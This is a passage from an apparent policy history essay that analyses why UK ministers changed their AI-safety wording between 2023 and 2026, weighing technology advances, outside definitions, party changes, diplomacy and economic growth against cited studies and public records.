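| September to November 2026: human control | Burnham, 2 to 4 months | AI agents, AI that helps to build AI | Warnings from the Institute, MI5 and campaigners | Britain's coming G20 presidency |

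Growth has no column because ministers gave it as a reason every time.

### Advances in the technology

If advances in AI drove the changes in wording, ministers should have adopted new terms soon after a visible advance, and those terms should describe what AI had just become able to do. The 2023 change fits this prediction well. Ritchie and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and it could attempt far more kinds of task than earlier systems that played games or recommended videos. Within ten months of its release, ministers had turned a team meant to build British capability into one that tested models for danger.

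The idea that AI could be dangerous had done little to change policy by itself. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", but no policy on extreme risks immediately followed. Sunak gave a more sober warning in 2023, when millions of people had used a chatbot, and he backed it with a summit and a team of researchers.

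*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) puts more weight on how people reacted to the technology. Using policy analysis that focuses on the role of ideas, Cheung found that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This differs from saying that the technology caused the change, because alarm does not always rise with advances in AI. For example, o3 and DeepSeek's model both showed how fast AI was advancing around the start of 2025, and weeks later ministers took "safety" out of the Institute's name.

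Case studies by Chatham House suggest that whether a crisis produces effective governance depends on how it is framed, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination exist and whether the main players' incentives align. In 2023 Sunak had the authority and the Taskforce, but AI companies had little incentive to accept binding rules. That would fit the outcome, a testing body without legal powers.

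Officials can reply that they simply followed new evidence about what models could do. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him in 2023 that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said.

This reply is more convincing for 2026 than for 2023. In October 2023 officials saw no significant risk of loss of control from existing systems. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models of GPT-4's level could slightly help a layperson attempt a biological attack, but not an expert. OpenAI later rated o1 and o3 as "medium" risks, a level at which a model gives experts meaningful help with known threats. The evidence therefore became stronger after ministers had adopted the language of danger. In 2023 they were acting on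 a forecast, which can be sensible. By November 2026 they had three years of the Institute's tests, and reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply.

### Definitions from outside government

If the government takes its wording from outsiders, its texts should closely match theirs and appear soon afterwards. The clearest case is from September 2023, when ministers' first definition of frontier AI repeated one that the Centre for the Governance of AI had posted in July. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both that post and the history by Ritchie and colleagues, so the fullest account of the period comes partly from someone who took part in it.

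Groups outside government had also used the language of 2026 earlier. On 24 September three organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Four days later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, demanded the same of AI companies. According to Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), it was responding to a joint statement by heads of state titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Burnham spoke of both self-improvement and control on 30 November. But the Institute had used the same terms in its letter to him, so the match proves only that the words were already in use.

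Politicians, including ministers, rarely name the sources of their wording. In January 2026, however, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Critics see AI companies as the main source of the new wording. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that years of outsourcing left the state dependent on contractors, while a few large firms acquired the money and computing power to build frontier AI. A government that cannot judge a technology for itself is likely to accept its makers' description. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But in September 2023, the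 president of the European Commission repeated a warning that company heads had signed that May, then praised voluntary rules.

The British record fits this explanation less well. Ministers wrote about catastrophic risk and "non-aligned" general intelligence in 2021, before ChatGPT and the company heads' warning, so the companies did not introduce the idea. They may have helped to move it from the back of a strategy to the prime minister's speeches.

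*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traces the word "safety" through OpenAI's texts. The word was rare between 2016 and 2018, and its use rose five-fold in 2023 and 2024, when it appeared alongside "risk" and terms for governance. The government's use of the word rose at about the same time, but OpenAI's should have risen first if ministers had learned it from the company. Both may have been responding to the same public alarm. However, the study covers only one company, and the texts it examines leave out what executives said in private meetings.

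Two academic studies look at what this way of speaking excludes. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane 2024) draws on research into how policymakers frame problems to examine the G7's Hiroshima process, OECD reports and the Bletchley summit. All three mostly treated generative AI as a matter of managing risk, paid little attention to what the technology was for, and gave the public a small role. Ulnicane calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with the "technological fix", a quick engineering solution to a social problem. *Governance fix for generative AI?*, a short summary of the article, argues that such technical solutions help companies promote their interests and let policymakers put off harder questions.

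In *'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who has the power to set the agenda. David Leslie also wrote the 2019 guide to AI safety. The paper contrasts the talk of a historic turning point with the voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes that came out of it. It argues that governments should treat AI as "a global public utility subject to democratic control".

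Burnham's fourth guardrail, that AI should serve science and medicine, partly addresses Ulnicane's complaint about purpose, but it still leaves the public with nothing to decide.

Ministers have tended to adopt outsiders' terms but not their policy demands. The July 2023 paper argued for regulating frontier developers, and ministers took its definition but left the companies' cooperation voluntary. In 2026 campaigners wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, and Burnham adopted the phrase without proposing a limit.

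### Prime ministers and parties

Three of the five changes in wording, those of 2023, 2025 and 2026, came in a prime minister's first year in office. This is weak evidence that new leaders change the wording to look different from their predecessors. About 48 of the 119 months from January 2017 to November 2026 (40%) fell within a prime minister's first year, so about two of the five changes would be expected then by chance.

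The shift of 2023 is more revealing, because ministers turned from building models to testing them without any change of prime minister or party.

The last two changes both happened under Labour. The government replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, then put "AI safety" at the top of its G20 agenda in November 2026. A party's beliefs cannot by themselves explain two moves in opposite directions within 21 months. The meaning of "safe" had also changed under the Conservatives, from the handling of data to the dangers of frontier models.

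Party affiliation has had more effect on promises to legislate, but even there, being in office seems to matter more than party. In opposition, Peter Kyle called for binding requirements on AI companies and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". As technology secretary, he said government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with such firms. Shearer and Davies quote this remark as a sign that Labour was unsure how far to challenge Silicon Valley. Once out of power, the Conservatives did not make an issue of what safety meant either. In *Labour is squandering Britain’s lead on the AI revolution*, Alan Mak attacked Labour's AI plan over missing funding, missing targets and higher taxes.

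The two dates are stronger evidence against a change of party as the cause than against Burnham's own influence, because he replaced Starmer between them. But he had no known position on AI when he took office. In *The six principles of AI*, Naughton (2026) wrote on 3 July that if Burnham had done much thinking about AI, "he's been keeping it to himself". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) placed his arrival in the context of strained public services, the cost of living and low trust in politicians. His government's first AI announcement, four days after he took office, was about better services and growth.

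Warnings about losing control of AI had also reached ministers before he did. In January 2026, peers quoted the head of MI5 and the Institute, which had described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Starmer's minister replied that the Institute's research was advice the government "listen to and take very seriously", according to Westminster Brief.

Kanishka Narayan was AI minister under both prime ministers. His language on loss of control hardened between March and October 2026, while his party and subject stayed the same, so the most likely causes are the new prime minister, events in those months, or both. One such event was an autonomous hack by an AI system, which an opinion piece in PoliticsHome cited as a reason to block superintelligent AI.

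### Standing abroad

If ministers choose their words to gain influence abroad, their language should change before big international meetings, towards terms that help them lead or that please an important ally. Britain wanted to lead before it became interested in frontier AI. In 2018 the Lords committee on AI suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The committee thought worries about superintelligent machines were "out of kilter with reality". The summit Britain hosted in 2023 was on a subject much closer to those worries. The wish for a summit therefore explains why ministers wanted a subject to lead on, but not why they chose this one.

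Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The summit's declaration kept the idea. Cuéllar (2023) called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The Institute for Government saw more personal motives, describing in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on a future in Silicon Valley. The suggestion about Silicon Valley is speculation, and the think tank presented it as such.

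The usual explanation for Britain's 2025 renaming is its closeness to the United States. By then, AI executives and politicians were talking less about long-term safety and more about innovation and rivalry between countries, according to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives speak. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, who went on to work for Trump, calling the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". They suggest that the renaming "perhaps" reflected a wish to match the language of American allies.

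Britain renamed its institute about four months before the United States renamed its own, so British ministers were not copying the new American title, which does not contain the word "security". They may still have guessed what Washington would welcome.

The words may have changed for many reasons. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argued that Britain depends heavily on American technology investment, and that limiting AI development could make its voice "irrelevant in DC and San Francisco". Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, said in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that she wanted Britain to gain leverage by becoming an indispensable partner. She also said that safety and security were not meant "to stifle innovation or speed".

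The events of 2026 are the hardest to explain by American influence. Trump was openly dismissive of AI safety, so a government that took its vocabulary from Washington would have kept saying "security". The British government was still doing so in September, when the former minister Darren Jones asked for a treaty and "a safety first approach" and a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain was "a world leader in AI security", as AJ Bell reported. But two months later Burnham's office was promoting an agreement on AI safety. American influence is easier to see in Burnham's choice of the G20 and his use of Trump's word "guardrails".

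### Economic growth

If growth is the lasting aim, we would expect ministers to keep giving the same reasons for safety as the dangers change, and to avoid rules that might deter investors. Both have happened. From 2018 onwards, Conservative and Labour ministers said that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, whether the threat was a leaked medical record or a state-sponsored hacker. None of them passed a law placing safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Even in his speech on the dangers of AI, Sunak said that "the easy speech for me to give" would have been about its "incredible opportunities" (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

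*A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025) compares Labour's plans with earlier policy and finds nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", meaning many ambitious launches that each changed little. Their digest of the article, *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, traces the interest in AI from May's Industrial Strategy through Johnson and Sunak to Starmer. They argue that the constant churn left basic problems unsolved, such as a shortage of computing power and slow adoption by small firms.

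In an early 2024 essay, the AI Now Institute describes four periods of policy, ending with a "pivot to 'AI safety'" in 2023. It finds in all four a wish to do well in an "arms race" between countries and anxiety about how narrow Britain's strengths were. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, for example, was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. The essay warns that the UK's AI Safety Institute might end up providing voluntary services to large AI companies.

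An aim that stayed constant cannot explain why the wording changed when it did. It is also compatible with nearly any wording. A minister who wants growth might avoid the word "safety" because it worries investors, or insist on it because an accident could turn people against AI. Ritchie and colleagues make the second argument, citing Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident that did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power.

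The government's pursuit of growth explains what ministers left undone much better than it explains why the words changed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour may have held back its promised AI law partly because it feared losing foreign investment, particularly from America. In January 2025 the government also replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans for promoting growth it thought inadequate.

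### Where the researchers disagree

Cheung found that Britain's approach shifted, while Critch and Luke emphasise continuity. Both can be right, because ministers gave AI policy a new subject in 2023 and built an institution around it, but still aimed for growth and preferred voluntary measures. Leslie and colleagues would probably accept that policy changed in these ways but say that the continuity matters more.

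There is sharper disagreement over whether the new language served the public. Officials thought that preventing a catastrophe was plainly in everyone's interest. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, argues that "public interest" is a vague phrase that can make particular uses of technology look legitimate. The essay's examples of harm are less dramatic, including publishers replacing editors and machines crowding people out of the places where they talk and learn online. Many officials would agree that these harms are real but would add, as they did before Bletchley, that other bodies were already working on present harms.

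Each account lacks some of the evidence needed to explain why the words changed. Cheung studies the alarm that followed ChatGPT, and one episode cannot show whether alarm usually changes policy. Ulnicane's three initiatives also came after ChatGPT, so they show what the framing had in common but don't allow comparison with an earlier period. The paper by Leslie and colleagues grew out of a discussion in a Turing Institute research group, according to a notice from a doctoral training centre, STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen co-authors paper accepted into the Harvard Data Science Review* (2024). The paper raises good questions about who sets the agenda, but a discussion among researchers cannot establish who drafted a minister's definition. Critch and Luke mainly examine whether Labour's plans will work, and the AI Now essay predates both the renaming and the events of 2026.

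*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a more systematic method. It analyses 25 American statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media for how they presented AI as a security issue. It identifies two dominant ways of speaking, one of which concentrated on threats from specific adversaries. Applying the same method to a fixed set of British texts from before and after each change would date the changes more exactly, though it would still describe what people said rather than why they said it.

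### What public texts leave out

A press release from Burnham's office on 30 November 2026 mentioned four of the five explanations: AI advancing "much faster than anyone expected", conversations with company heads, Britain's G20 presidency, and the hope that AI would "drive growth". It left out only party, which no government would give as its reason. The release doesn't rank the four or show whether Burnham would have acted if one of them had been absent.

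He was more forthcoming with MPs. In the transcript published by Byrne, he said he had picked up comments "from various quarters" while preparing for the G20, and had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He named the Institute, the AI companies and other leaders as sources of his intervention. This testimony is useful, but a prime minister has much more reason to credit wide consultation than to mention polling or a wish to make his mark.

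Records like the Institute's four-page letter usually stay private. This one became public because Burnham asked for it to be published, on the day it supported what he wanted to say. The same files may contain advice that contradicted his position.

People who have taken part in policymaking can fill some of the gaps. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey draw on their experience of contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada. They say experts often play an ambivalent part in consultations, which can end up spreading hype and a sense that AI is inevitable. But two researchers see only part of what happens, and ministers make many decisions elsewhere.

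Other records could test particular explanations. Drafts of the September 2023 announcement, with officials' comments, would show who added the definition of frontier AI and whether anyone objected. Messages between London and Washington from the winter of 2024 to 2025 could show whether the Americans raised the word "safety". The dates on early drafts of the new name would show whether ministers had chosen it before Trump took office. For 2026, the most useful records would be officials' advice to Starmer in his last months and to Burnham in his first. If both men received the same warnings, Burnham's own choices would seem a more important part of the explanation. If the warnings became much more serious in the autumn, the view that ministers followed the evidence would look stronger.

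Most of these papers will stay closed for years. The Freedom of Information Act allows departments to withhold material about how they formed a policy, unless the public interest favours release. Government records normally reach The National Archives after about 20 years, so the files on Bletchley should arrive in the early 2040s. Until then, historians will depend on leaks, inquiries and interviews with former ministers recalling their own decisions.
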